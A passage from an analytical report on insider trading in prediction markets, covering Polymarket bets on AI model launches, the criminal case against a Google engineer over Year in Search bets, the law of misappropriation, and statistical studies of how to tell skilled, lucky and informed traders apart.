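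A confident and correct prediction that a model won't be released by a given date can be as informative as one that it will. By June 2026, people had traded $369,000 on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by the 15th of that month, and the price of No had reached 100 percent, according to Struct. But traders don't need inside knowledge to be confident when the deadline is close and the company has announced nothing.

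### How a wallet attracts suspicion

Unusual Whales looks for new accounts that make large, concentrated bets at an unusual time, according to TradeInformer's *Unusual Whales launches insider trading tool for prediction markets*. Nechepurenko proposed a score that uses similar clues, combining a wallet's age, previous trading, sources of money and how close its bet was to the end of the market. The reasoning is that an employee with one secret doesn't need a trading history and may open a new account to avoid being recognised. She is also likely to bet more than someone who is guessing, and to wait until the release date is firm.

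Lucky outsiders can fit the same description. Across Polymarket, 14 percent of bets of $2,500 or more on unlikely outcomes win, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*. If 500 people with no inside knowledge each opened a wallet and made one such bet on an OpenAI launch, about 70 would win at that rate, nearly as many as the 77 positions that Unusual Whales flagged. The rate for guesswork is probably lower, since insiders may have placed some of the winning bets. Judging the flagged wallets properly requires knowing how many new wallets made equally large bets on OpenAI and lost.

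Luck can also explain a run of wins. If each of the 1,104 people who traded the GPT-5 contract went on to make five bets at even odds, about 35 of them would win all five by luck. An investigator who searched for traders with perfect records would find those 35 and might have trouble telling them from employees.

Win rates can also mislead when they aren't compared with share prices. Polysights, a rival tracking service, posts suspicious trades on X, and about 85 percent of them have won, according to Gizmodo. One of them was the $40,000 browser bet, made at an average price of 85 cents a share. If all the posted trades had cost that much, an 85 percent win rate would be what the prices implied, and a follower who copied every trade would have broken even. If the average price was 50 cents, the same win rate would be strong evidence of inside knowledge.

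These services also have a commercial incentive to flag many supposed insiders, because their customers pay for tips and finding more of them makes a service more attractive. Unusual Whales built its tool with Polymarket and markets it to small investors who want to follow large or well-informed traders, according to *Unusual Whales Extends Insider Radar to Prediction Markets With “Unusual Predictions”* (Kirui, 2026). Polysights has 24,000 users and received a $25,000 grant from Polymarket. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has also praised insider betting, telling Axios that his site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

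When followers copy a flagged trade, they push the price further in the same direction. This can help the public if the first buyer was an insider, because one person's modest stake then moves the price more. But copying amplifies a mistaken bet just as much, and it makes later buying hard to interpret. After Polysights publicised a large bet on the browser, a new wallet buying the same shares might have belonged to a second employee or to one of the service's followers.

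Patient insiders are harder to catch. An employee who learned a launch date a month ahead could use an old account full of sports bets, buy a few hundred dollars' worth of shares at a time, and sell before the contract settled. This is roughly how the insider in Kyle's model behaves, and a screen for new wallets and late bets would not flag any of it. 0xinsider, another tracking service, gives extra weight to new wallets and to bets that are large for a quiet market. Of the 27,524 trades it has flagged, 91.4 percent came in the last hour before the contract settled.

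That figure could mean that insiders nearly always wait until the end, that the screen misses those who bet earlier, or that many of the flagged traders had just read the news. Polymarket may settle a launch contract some time after the company's announcement, and until then anyone can buy any remaining cheap shares. Katja Grace did much the same on Manifold when she bet as soon as the extinction statement appeared online. Under all three explanations, the flag comes too late to serve as a warning.

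### What a launch date says about capability

The Gemini 3 contracts paid if Google made a model "explicitly named Gemini 3.0", or a recognised successor to Gemini 2.0, available to the general public. An open beta or an open waiting list counted, but a closed test did not. The GPT-5 contract used almost the same wording. The payouts did not depend on how capable the models were.

A company also chooses its own version numbers, so it can attach a new number to a modest improvement or release a major advance as an update to an old model. In the second case, a contract on the next number pays nothing. Gemini 3.0 Flash was the launch with the longest notice, nineteen days, but outsiders learned almost nothing new about the state of AI from that notice, because the model was a lesser version of one the public had been using since 18 November.

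A launch date carries some information. If traders suddenly expect a model months ahead of schedule, its developers may have made faster progress than outsiders assumed, and a government could ask to test the model before release. An early launch could equally mean that the company was hurrying to respond to a rival's release.

Companies also usually set a release date after staff have learned, through training and testing, what the model can do. Even an insider who bets as soon as she hears the date therefore reveals nothing during the earlier period, when only the lab knows about the new ability. She can't use these contracts to bet on the ability itself. If she has seen a model do something alarming in testing and expects the company to hold it back, she can profit by buying No on the release. The price would then fall, just as it would if the model had turned out badly and needed more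 work.

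## The Google engineer charged over search-data bets, and the law on insider betting

The AlphaRaccoon account's bets on Google's search rankings show more about how an insider affects a price than its launch bet does, because court papers give the dates when the trader allegedly looked up the answer. Federal authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, in New York on 27 May 2026 and accused him of using the account to trade on the company's confidential data. He is an Italian citizen who lives in Switzerland, and he entered no plea at his first hearing, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). In July his lawyers told a Manhattan judge that they were considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York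 describes every fact in its announcement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, as an allegation.

### What prosecutors allege

Each December Google publishes Year in Search, its lists of the year's top trending searches. In October 2025 Polymarket began taking bets on the results, including who would top the list of people, according to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Spagnuolo could allegedly see the rankings early, through an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner.

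Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* describes the alleged sequence. The engineer looked at the data on about 15 October and started betting the next day, initially on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to come first. On 27 November he looked again, saw that a young singer called d4vd had overtaken Lamar, and bet on d4vd about three hours later. Google published the results on 4 December. By then the account had risked about $2.75 million on some 25 outcomes, and it made about $1.2 million.

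Most of the money was bet on No. The complaint, as Lee quotes it, lists four of these bets. The last column below is calculated from the stakes and prices.

| Contract | Staked on No | Average price of No | Gain if No won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori ranks first | $937,688 | 85 cents | $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV ranks first | $613,587 | 56 cents | $482,000 |
| Donald Trump ranks first | $509,149 | 90 cents | $57,000 |
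| Donald Trump ranks in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | $88,000 |

These four bets account for about four-fifths of the money at risk and nearly $800,000 of the profit. Traders already thought No was the more likely result in all four cases, and very likely in two, so the bets don't fit the complaint's description of the account as betting on outcomes "that the market treated as unlikely".

The account's near-perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only one person can rank first, so a trader who knows the winner can win No bets on everyone else. A careful outsider may also have been able to make some of the bets without inside information. Jones observed in *Singer d4vd has been named the top trending person on Google* that the rankings seem to reflect how much searches for a person rose during the year, not the total number. Anyone who understood this had a lawful reason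 to doubt that Donald Trump would rank first, since people search for him heavily every year. The bet on d4vd is much harder to explain that way, because it allegedly came three hours after Spagnuolo saw the singer's name at the top of the internal list.

### How the price of d4vd responded

When the account bet on d4vd, the market price implied that the singer had almost no chance. Entrepreneur reported that one of the account's bets was for $381. Two days later, on 29 November, the price was still only 0.2 percent, according to Squiffs in *Polymarket Users Suspect Insider Trading After Google Trend Markets Crown Surprise Winner*. Someone who consulted Polymarket that day, five days before the announcement, would have put d4vd's chance at 1 in 500.

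The account staked about $10,600 in total on d4vd, and Jones reported that the stake was worth more than $200,000 after the result. That implies an average price of roughly five cents a share, far above the price on 29 November. Either the account's own orders temporarily used up the cheapest offers, or it bought some of its shares at a higher price in the last few days.

The $10,600 stake was less than half a percent of what the account risked. The rest of its money could lower the prices of the favourites, but an outsider who saw the Pope's price fall could tell only that somebody doubted he would win, not who would win instead. The No bets were also safer for the trader if the internal ranking changed again, because they would pay whether Lamar or d4vd finished first.

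It had changed once already. For six weeks the best inside information available to the account pointed to Lamar, and a price that fully reflected it would have implied a high probability of the wrong result. An employee at an AI lab who sees early test results for a half-trained model could be misled in the same way.

The FBI's Assistant Director, James Barnacle, said Spagnuolo had "elevated access", but a Google spokesperson said he had used "a tool available to all employees", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*. If the spokesperson was right, any of Google's employees, who number well over 100,000, could have looked up the leader and bought d4vd shares at a fraction of a cent. The price on 29 November suggests that hardly any of them did.

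The market was also not small by the standards of AI contracts. Accrue lists a final volume of $14.0 million for the d4vd contract, nearly twice the volume of the Pope contract. Some of this trading may have come after the result was known. Squiffs called it a rare case in which Polymarket and many of its best traders were "utterly wrong".

After the result, observers publicly identified AlphaRaccoon as a probable insider, and the username then disappeared from the account. Morrison Foerster notes that their suspicions came before the official investigation and, according to the regulator's complaint, informed it. The public trading record therefore helped catch a suspect but didn't help anyone forecast the ranking.

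### Why betting on a secret can be fraud

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, filed a civil complaint on the day of the arrest. The CFTC and the prosecutors both rely on Rule 180.1, the CFTC's general rule against fraud and manipulation. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the criminal charge is that Spagnuolo traded swaps, a type of derivative, for personal gain using material nonpublic information obtained in breach of a duty. Information is "material" if it is important enough to matter to a trader.

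The oldest theory of insider trading in American securities law, the "classical" theory, would not cover Spagnuolo's bets on Polymarket. Under this theory, executives and employees owe a duty to their company's shareholders, so an executive who buys shares from them while hiding good news deceives people he is supposed to serve. Spagnuolo wasn't trading Google's shares, and he owed no such duty to the strangers who took the other side of his bets.

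The authorities rely on misappropriation instead. Under this theory, a person who secretly uses someone else's confidential information for private gain deceives its owner. The CFTC claims that Spagnuolo owed Google "a duty of trust and confidence" and broke it, according to FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*. The prosecutors, quoted in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), also stress that he knew the outcome when his counterparties did not, but the legal wrong is the one done to Google.

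So a trader who works out a release date from public clues commits no fraud, however large her advantage. An employer could also remove the deception by knowingly letting its staff bet on its secrets. Whether a lab employee's bet is illegal under this theory depends heavily on what her employer has forbidden.

### Doubts about the charges

Prosecutors added a charge of wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. Whether a secret counts as property is still unsettled in the New York courts. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of the online marketplace OpenSea. He had bought digital collectibles before OpenSea featured them on its homepage. According to Sidley, the court held that confidential business information is property only if it has independent economic value to the business, much as a trade secret does.

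The complaint against Spagnuolo seems written to address this objection. It emphasizes the money Google spends on Year in Search and the attention and advertising revenue the company could lose if the results came out early. Google's remark that every employee could use the tool may help the defence, since a company does not usually give its entire staff access to its most valuable secrets. An AI lab would have less trouble proving that an unreleased model's abilities are valuable, because its business depends on them.

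The commodities charge doesn't require the information to be property, but it does require the contracts to be swaps. The statutory definition includes contracts that depend on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Sidley expects this to be harder to show for a list of popular searches than for the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, which could affect oil prices. In the case of a soldier charged over bets on Maduro's capture, prosecutors have argued that such contracts "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The court has left the question for his trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). The release of a major AI model can move the share prices of its developer and its rivals, so a contract on a release should meet the definition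 more easily than a contract on searches for d4vd.

Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland, which raises a further problem because American derivatives law applies abroad only where the activity has a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce, or effect on it. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, compare the case with that of Phillips, a British hedge-fund founder who pushed the exchange rate between the dollar and the South African rand past a level that triggered a payout to him. Phillips acted entirely from abroad, but an American bank, Morgan Stanley, had to pay $20 million as a result, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2025.

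Prosecutors have not alleged that anyone on the other side of Spagnuolo's trades was in the United States, and Polymarket's international platform bars American customers. Prosecutors point out that the team choosing which contracts to list works mainly in New York, and that some of the computers that validate trades are in the United States. The trial court in the Phillips case had already ruled that the location of servers was not a sufficient link to the country. Goldstein and colleagues think the harm to Google, an American company, may be the government's best argument, though no court has tested it.

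This defence would be of little help to a researcher who lives in San Francisco and works for an American lab. Goldstein and colleagues think the hardest person to prosecute would be a foreign resident who takes information from a foreign company and trades on the international platform. An employee of a Chinese lab who bet from China would fit that description.

### What employers forbid

According to prosecutors, Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies. Google called betting on such information "a serious breach". Google DeepMind belongs to the same corporate group. OpenAI's ban is more explicit. The company has told staff that the ban covers prediction markets, and it fired an employee under that ban over bets on them.

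Sidley found that many corporate policies focus on publicly traded securities and don't mention prediction markets by name. An employee under such a policy might think that betting on a launch date is allowed, even though it could still be fraud if the employee has a general duty of confidentiality. Debevoise advises companies to name event contracts in their rules and to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches, platform rankings and data releases. If AI labs follow this advice, their employees will find it hard to claim that they misunderstood the rules.

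Companies can enforce such rules by comparing their access logs with trading records. Google's systems allegedly recorded when Spagnuolo opened the data, and Polymarket's blockchain recorded when AlphaRaccoon traded. Debevoise notes that the complaint relies heavily on the order of these events and recommends that companies log and review access to sensitive information before its release. A lab that logs who has read a model's test results could draw up a list of suspects within hours of an unusual bet.

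Tracing the money can also identify the trader. After the contracts paid out, AlphaRaccoon allegedly moved about 5.045 million dollar-linked tokens to another wallet, swapped them for other cryptocurrencies and used a service that advertises privacy. Those steps led to the money-laundering charge. Money laundering and wire fraud each carry up to 20 years in prison, and the commodities charge carries up to ten.

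Sidley reported in June 2026 that one leading platform would require certain users to verify their employer before trading in markets where it saw a higher risk of insider trading or manipulation. This check could keep a lab's staff from trading contracts on their own company, but it would not stop a friend to whom they had passed inside information.

### Whether the law should allow insiders to trade

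The legal scholars Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir want the authorities to enforce confidentiality duties in prediction markets. One argument for enforcement, raised after the extinction statement leaked, is that people who fear leaks share their plans with fewer colleagues.

Enforcement may also protect the market itself. Gergely Orosz, who writes about the software industry, said after the Year in Search result that people who trade there without inside knowledge are "probably giving free money to insiders". If enough of them agree and leave, insiders will have nobody to trade with. Many ordinary traders bet for fun and may stay despite their losses, but the professional firms that keep quotes available are more likely to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdraw.

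Macey and Enriques, also legal scholars, argue in *Different Markets* that the law should allow lawfully informed trading and aim enforcement at manipulation. Informed trading improves a market's prices even when other bettors lose money to it, while manipulation makes prices worse.

The CFTC's case against George Santos, a former congressman, is an example of the second kind of conduct. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*, the agency found that he traded a contract on the State of the Union address whose outcome he could influence, and made misleading statements about his travel plans to move the price in favor of whichever position he held at the time. This made the price a worse forecast. A lab employee who bets on a launch in line with what they know makes the price a better forecast, but one who can also delay the launch could do what Santos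 did.

The scholars may disagree little about lab staff. If a bet that breaks a promise to an employer doesn't count as lawful, allowing lawfully informed trading would protect researchers, journalists' readers and clever guessers, but few employees of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised insider betting even more strongly, but his company's commercial position has since become more complicated. In April 2026 a Fortune headline described Polymarket and Kalshi as "racing to ban insider trading", while the economist behind the theory of prediction markets called it "the whole point". A platform that wants regulators' approval and ordinary customers has reasons to restrict insiders, even if their trades make its prices more accurate.

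The secret's value to the public should affect which argument wins. Nobody outside Google needed to know a week early that d4vd would top a list, and prosecutors say that keeping the list secret until its release is worth money to Google. Early knowledge of a dangerous AI capability could be worth far more to the public than the lab's secrecy is to its owners. But that comparison doesn't matter under misappropriation law, so an employee who bet on such a capability against her employer's rules would face the same charge as the Google engineer.

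### Prices without the people who know

Glosten and Milgrom's model gives a rough idea of the drawbacks and benefits of enforcement. In the earlier example, the fair chance was 10 percent and one customer in five was an insider. When the event was true, the price reached 90 cents after an average of 55 customers. The market maker initially bought at about 7 cents and sold at 14.

Suppose that arrests deter most insiders, so that only one customer in twenty knows the outcome. The market maker can then buy at about 9 cents and sell at about 11, which makes trading much cheaper for everyone else. But each purchase carries less information, so it takes about 880 customers for the price to reach 90 cents, sixteen times as many as before. If cheaper trading attracted sixteen times as many customers a day, the price would get there just as quickly. If it only doubled their number, the price would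 take eight times as long, and most of the lead time could disappear. With no insiders, trading would not reveal the outcome, however many customers there were.

Deterrence is also unlikely to affect all insiders equally. If exposure cost an employee $3 million in legal fees and lost pay and shares, even a 1 percent chance of being caught would carry an expected cost of $30,000. That is far more than the roughly $3,300 that each of four accounts made on the release of GPT-5.2, but far less than the $1.2 million that AlphaRaccoon allegedly made. Small bets on thinly traded AI contracts would stop first, as would bets by senior staff with valuable shares, who are often the first to learn of a new capability.

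The people who continue to trade would include lawful researchers, foreigners who feel safe from American courts, friends of employees, and insiders who underestimate the risk. The public could still learn a good deal from their trades about launch dates, which leave traces in software updates and press reports, but much less about a result that only a few people inside a lab have seen. Any remaining insiders would also have more reason to split their orders and use old accounts, making their buying harder for outsiders to recognise.

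How much warning the public would lose depends on how much it was getting before. When AlphaRaccoon bet on d4vd in November 2025, prosecutors had not yet brought a criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. Although the trader allegedly knew who was leading and had millions of dollars to bet, the price on d4vd was 0.2 percent two days later.

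## What the full record of Polymarket trades shows about informed traders

Reported cases of suspected insider trading are nearly all winning bets, so they can't show how common insider trading is or how much it contributes to the accuracy of market prices. Polymarket's blockchain also records losing trades, which lets researchers search the whole record. Two large studies did so in 2026. One identified 967 suspected insider accounts and the other 210,718 suspicious positions, because they defined suspicion very differently.

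### Skill and luck in 1.72 million accounts

Roberto Gomez-Cram, a finance professor at London Business School, and three colleagues analysed Polymarket's complete trading history from 2023 to 2025, which covers $13.76 billion of trades by 1.72 million accounts in 210,322 markets. They wanted to know whether accurate prices come from the whole crowd or from a few traders who know more than the rest.

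Total profit is a poor guide to who knows more, because one lucky bet on a long shot can outweigh many bad ones. The researchers instead compared each account with simulated copies of itself, a method called sign randomisation. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes how it works:

1. Take all of an account's trades and keep the contracts, prices, sizes and times as they were.
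2. Toss a coin for each event. On tails, reverse every trade the account made on that event, so that a purchase becomes a sale and a profit becomes an equal loss. The trades on one event flip together because someone who bets that Trump will win and that Harris will lose has really made one decision.
3. Add up the profit across all events.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how many of the simulated copies did at least as well as the real account.

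If fewer than 5 percent of an account's copies did as well as the account itself, the researchers call it a skilled winner. Suppose an account made $100 on each of nine events and lost $100 on a tenth. About 1 percent of its copies would do as well, so it counts as skilled. With eight wins and two losses, 5.5 percent of its copies would do as well, so it counts as a lucky winner.

| Class | Share of accounts |
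|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.1% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

Skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30 percent of all gains, and lucky winners took nearly all the rest. Even among the most profitable accounts, only 12 percent showed skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. Someone who copied the most profitable traders would therefore mostly be copying lucky people.

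Some accounts would also pass the 5 percent threshold by luck. Of 100,000 people who chose sides by tossing coins, about 5,000 would pass, so the number of accounts that pass is weak evidence of skill by itself. The researchers therefore split the events at random into two sets, classified accounts on one set, and tested them again on the other. Of the accounts that passed the first test, 44 percent passed the second, compared with about 5 percent expected from luck alone and about 10 percent found in studies of mutual-fund managers. Because the events were split at random rather than by date, this doesn't show that a trader who was skilled in 2023 was still skilled in 2025.

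Another problem is that the simulated copies choose sides at random, while many real traders don't. A trader who always buys favourites at a fair price of 90 cents has about a 35 percent chance of winning ten in a row, gaining ten cents a share on each trade. If she does, only about 1 in 1,000 of her copies would do as well, because every reversed trade turns a gain into a loss. On Nechepurenko's description of the test, she would count as skilled, and she might well pass again on a second set of events.

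In the study, the skilled accounts' orders predicted both the final outcome and the next movement in the price. The second result is harder to explain away, because a fair price doesn't tend to rise after someone buys a favourite. At least some of these traders must have known something that the price did not yet reflect.

The skilled traders seem to have got their information mostly from public sources. Their accounts traded in 78 markets on average, many of them unrelated, and no insider has secrets about that many subjects. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026), which summarises the study, attributes the traders' success to reacting faster to news, analysing public data better, exploiting inconsistent prices and betting against the crowd's habitual mistakes. The other traders accounted for about 70 percent of the volume but contributed almost no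 information.

If that is right, Polymarket's general accuracy is weak evidence that its prices reveal secrets. Polymarket can be accurate about elections and football because a few people study polls and injury reports, even if its prices contain no information about a model that only its developers have seen.

Company earnings are a closer parallel to lab secrets, because staff know the figures before the public does. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram reports a separate study of contracts on whether companies would beat analysts' forecasts. One day before the announcements, the markets were right 78 percent of the time and the analysts 62 percent. Part of that advantage could have come from insiders, but it could also have come from traders who noticed something the analysts had missed. In either case, a forecast made one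 day ahead gives very little notice.

### Accounts that traded on one event

An insider with one secret can't pass the skill test. After a single winning event, about half of the simulated copies do as well as the real account, however much it won. A perfect record must cover at least five events before it is less than 5 percent likely by luck, and the main analysis includes only accounts with at least ten. Three new accounts that won heavily on the capture of Nicolás Maduro were therefore classified as lucky winners.

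Gomez-Cram and colleagues looked for such people separately. In the April version of their paper, they flagged an account if it opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event and then stopped trading. It also had to have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. They found 1,950 such accounts, with a median profit of $2,758 and a mean of about $15,000.

The flagged accounts' orders strongly predicted how events would turn out, but the researchers had selected only accounts that made money, and nearly any group chosen this way will have backed the right side. The orders also predicted the next change in price, which is a better sign of real information, but that result was much weaker (a t-statistic of 2.5, compared with 8.7 for outcomes, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance).

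These accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, according to crypto.news. But prices were not significantly closer to the eventual outcome when the accounts traded more. Their bets may have been too small, or placed too close to the announcement, to reduce the average error much.

The number of suspected insider accounts had fallen to 967 by the June version of the paper, about 1 in every 1,800. Macey and Enriques report that these accounts made up 0.2 percent of trading volume and 1.3 percent of profits, and appeared in 6 percent of markets. The researchers had looked for accounts with implausibly good records in markets prone to insider trading, suspicious timing, and a willingness to buy at almost any price. Because the revision halved the count, neither the earlier number nor the later one is a reliable estimate of how many insiders there are.

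The true number could be lower or higher. Nechepurenko lists several kinds of people who would fit the April description without knowing anything secret. Some join during a famous event, place one bet and lose interest. Others open new accounts to collect promotional rewards, or keep each bet in a separate account for privacy. The description would also miss an insider who used an old account, made only $800, or stayed to bet on something else.

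### What a 70 percent win rate shows

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched more broadly. They examined over 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored each combination of one wallet and one market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score combined five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
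- how large it was compared with the trader's usual bets
- how profitable it was
- how close it came to the event
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

They flagged 210,718 of these pairs, and 69.9 percent of them made money. The total profit was about $143 million, an average of roughly $700 per pair.

Because profit was one of the signals, the win rate is not independent evidence that the traders knew anything. If 1,000 people each bet on a coin toss and 500 win, a screen that keeps all the winners and 200 of the losers will produce a set of flagged bets with a 71 percent win rate, even though nobody could have known how the coins would land.

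Mitts and Ofir also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see what chance would produce. The actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the result expected from chance. Such a test corrects for using profit as a selection signal only if researchers repeat the whole selection on every shuffled dataset, so that lucky winners have the same opportunity to be chosen. With 200,000 observations, even a tiny edge can be many standard deviations from chance, so the result is little help in judging how large the traders' advantage was. It also can't show whether that advantage came from a secret or from careful research.

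As with the tracking services' tips, the win rate is more informative when compared with the prices the traders paid. Mitts and Ofir made this comparison in a later version of their paper, for the 197,705 flagged pairs whose markets had resolved. Macey and Enriques report that the prices implied 74.35 percent of the traders would win, and 75.03 percent did. The difference, which the paper reports as 0.69 percentage points, amounts to about 1,350 extra wins.

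Even that small excess may not require inside knowledge. Macey and Enriques cite a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, which found that cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply. Favourites, by contrast, tend to be slightly underpriced. If Polymarket has the same bias, people who buy at an average of 74 cents should win slightly more often than the prices imply.

Profits give a different picture from the win rate. The flagged traders made about $119 million more than expected given the prices they paid. All of that excess came from the pairs with the highest suspicion scores, which earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the lower-scoring pairs earned $52.8 million less. Some large, well-timed bets clearly did very well. But profit helped determine the score, so high-scoring pairs would beat low-scoring ones to some extent even if everyone were guessing.

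Mitts and Ofir first described the $143 million as "almost certainly a lower bound", because they had excluded positions below $500 and could not detect traders who deliberately kept their bets small. They dropped this interpretation in the later version, where they present the flagged pairs as candidates for investigation rather than a count of insiders. Mitts also stresses in a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, that the analysis is "just a statistical screen".

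Researchers can avoid the circularity by choosing which bets to study before checking which ones won. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective did this when it counted large bets on unlikely outcomes. Overall, 14 percent of those bets won, which does not suggest widespread inside knowledge, although bets on military events won far more often.

### Price rises before the news

A third approach starts with prices instead of traders. Nechepurenko's information-leakage score, used earlier to look for leaks before product launches, measures how much of a contract's total price movement came before the public news. Investigators could use a high score to decide which contract to examine, but not to learn who moved its price or how that person knew.

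Nechepurenko reports that 87.5 percent of documented insider cases involve deadline contracts. That is either seven of the eight publicly reported episodes in the inventory or 28 of the 32 contracts they cover. The percentage does not show that insiders prefer deadline contracts unless we also know how common these contracts are on Polymarket as a whole. More than half of the 32 contracts also concern just two episodes, the American operations in Iran and Venezuela.

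Nechepurenko could calculate the score for only one of the 32 documented cases, a contract on American approval of a Bitcoin investment fund. The score was 0.012, meaning that about 1 percent of the price movement happened before the news. Another 14 contracts were worded too ambiguously to identify a single moment when the event occurred. For example, people could disagree about which action counts in a contract on whether one country will "strike" another.

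Small errors in dating can reverse the result. When Nechepurenko checked the dates of 50 events a second time, the two attempts agreed on the exact day in only 57.8 percent of cases, against a target of 90 percent. One contract about Iran scored 0.11 when measured up to the first news report, suggesting a small leak. When measured up to an hour before the contract resolved, the score was −0.33, suggesting that the price was moving the wrong way.

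The formula also exaggerates small movements when the outcome already looks nearly certain. In Nechepurenko's example, a contract that opens at 94 cents and rises to 99.6 before the news scores 0.93, although its price has moved by less than six cents. To avoid such cases, the method excludes any contract that opens below 10 cents or above 90. This seriously limits its use for detecting capability jumps. By definition, outsiders think such jumps are unlikely, so a contract on one might well open below 10 cents and never receive a score.

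### How many flagged traders are insiders?

Even a good screen will mostly flag innocent people if insiders are rare. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an insider, close to the proportion that Gomez-Cram and colleagues flagged in April. Suppose also that a screen catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, the numbers are:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
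|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 100 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,078 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 flagged accounts, about 4 percent, belong to insiders. For insiders to hold half of the flagged accounts, the screen could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,250 innocent accounts.

The results from Mitts and Ofir's later version allow a rough check on this figure. The check assumes that every insider wins, that everyone else wins as often as prices imply, and that both groups pay the same average price. That price implied a 74 percent chance of winning, so the insiders' win rate would exceed it by about 26 percentage points. To produce an overall excess of 0.69 points, insiders would have to make up about 2.7 percent of the flagged pairs, or some 5,300.

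Fewer insiders would explain the same excess if they usually buy at lower prices, and there could be more if the other flagged traders win less often than prices imply. The calculation also counts skilled researchers as insiders whenever they are certain of the outcome. It is only a guide to scale, but it gives no reason to think that most of the 210,718 pairs involved secrets.

The screen's alerts are much more accurate when it is applied only to markets where insiders are likely to trade. If 1 account in 50 belonged to an insider, the same screen would flag 1,600 insiders and 1,960 other people, so about 45 percent of its alerts would be correct. The share of insiders could be that high for some corporate events. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that insider trading occurs in the stock market before one in five mergers, and it is more common when many people know the secret. Many people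 know about a large AI launch in advance, though employees have less to gain from trading on it because the market is thin.

A second clue can also reduce false alarms. In the original example, suppose investigators keep only accounts that also show a second suspicious feature, which 80 percent of insiders and 5 percent of innocent people have. That leaves 64 insiders and about 100 others, so nearly 40 percent of the remaining alerts are correct. The improvement depends on the two clues being independent. A new wallet and a short trading history, for instance, nearly always occur together, so finding both adds little more than finding one.

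The available clues are even weaker for early warning, because a bettor's profit and later inactivity become known only after the event. The timing signal in Mitts and Ofir's method also gives more weight to bets placed very close to the market's expiry, when little time remains for anyone to respond.

### Skilled research and inside access

Trading records are much better at separating skill from luck than at separating skill from inside access. A long run of wins across unrelated markets points to research, because no single job gives someone inside information about elections, football and cryptocurrency. One large win from a new account could come from inside access, a lucky guess or good research.

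Many traders, such as the account that traded only on OpenAI events, fall between these patterns. Some professional traders appear to copy likely insiders, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The copiers' records look like those of skilled researchers, although some of their information came from a leak.

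Mitts and Ofir don't try to distinguish research from inside access. Most of the 20 most suspicious trades they flagged concerned the 2024 American election, according to Coinlive. Mitts told Columbia Law School that some election traders had built detailed state and county models, and that he would class the results as nonpublic information because nobody else had them. Legally, this is very different from trading on an employer's secrets, but both can produce the same trading record.

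The source of a trader's advantage also affects how much a government could learn from a price. A government could hire its own analysts to follow a lab's publications, job advertisements and computer purchases, and they might reach the same conclusions as a skilled trader. They couldn't learn an unpublished test result from those sources. A price that moves because of good public research may still be useful, but it doesn't show that the price reflects what lab employees know.

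AI contracts are a small part of the evidence. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency account for about 90 percent of trading volume in Gomez-Cram and colleagues' data, and technology shares the remainder with culture, the economy and finance. Nechepurenko notes that the researchers have not released results on skill by category, so their 3 percent figure can't be applied to people who trade AI contracts.

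Of the 911,237 Polymarket contracts in Nechepurenko's records, 20,645 concerned corporate disclosures, a category that includes product launches, mergers, executive appointments and AI models. Only 1,711 of those had resolved and attracted at least $50,000 in trading. Below that amount, the index used to look up trades consistently returned none. The inventory of documented insider cases contains only one corporate case, the bets on Google's search rankings, and none in which the secret was an AI system's capabilities.

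## Military secrets in market prices

Nobody has yet documented a bet on an AI system's secret abilities, so the closest parallel is betting on military operations. Like an unreleased model, a planned raid is known to a limited group of people who have promised to keep quiet, and the stakes are high. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, counted 2,270 military and defence markets that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026, with $1.9 billion of trading.

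### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

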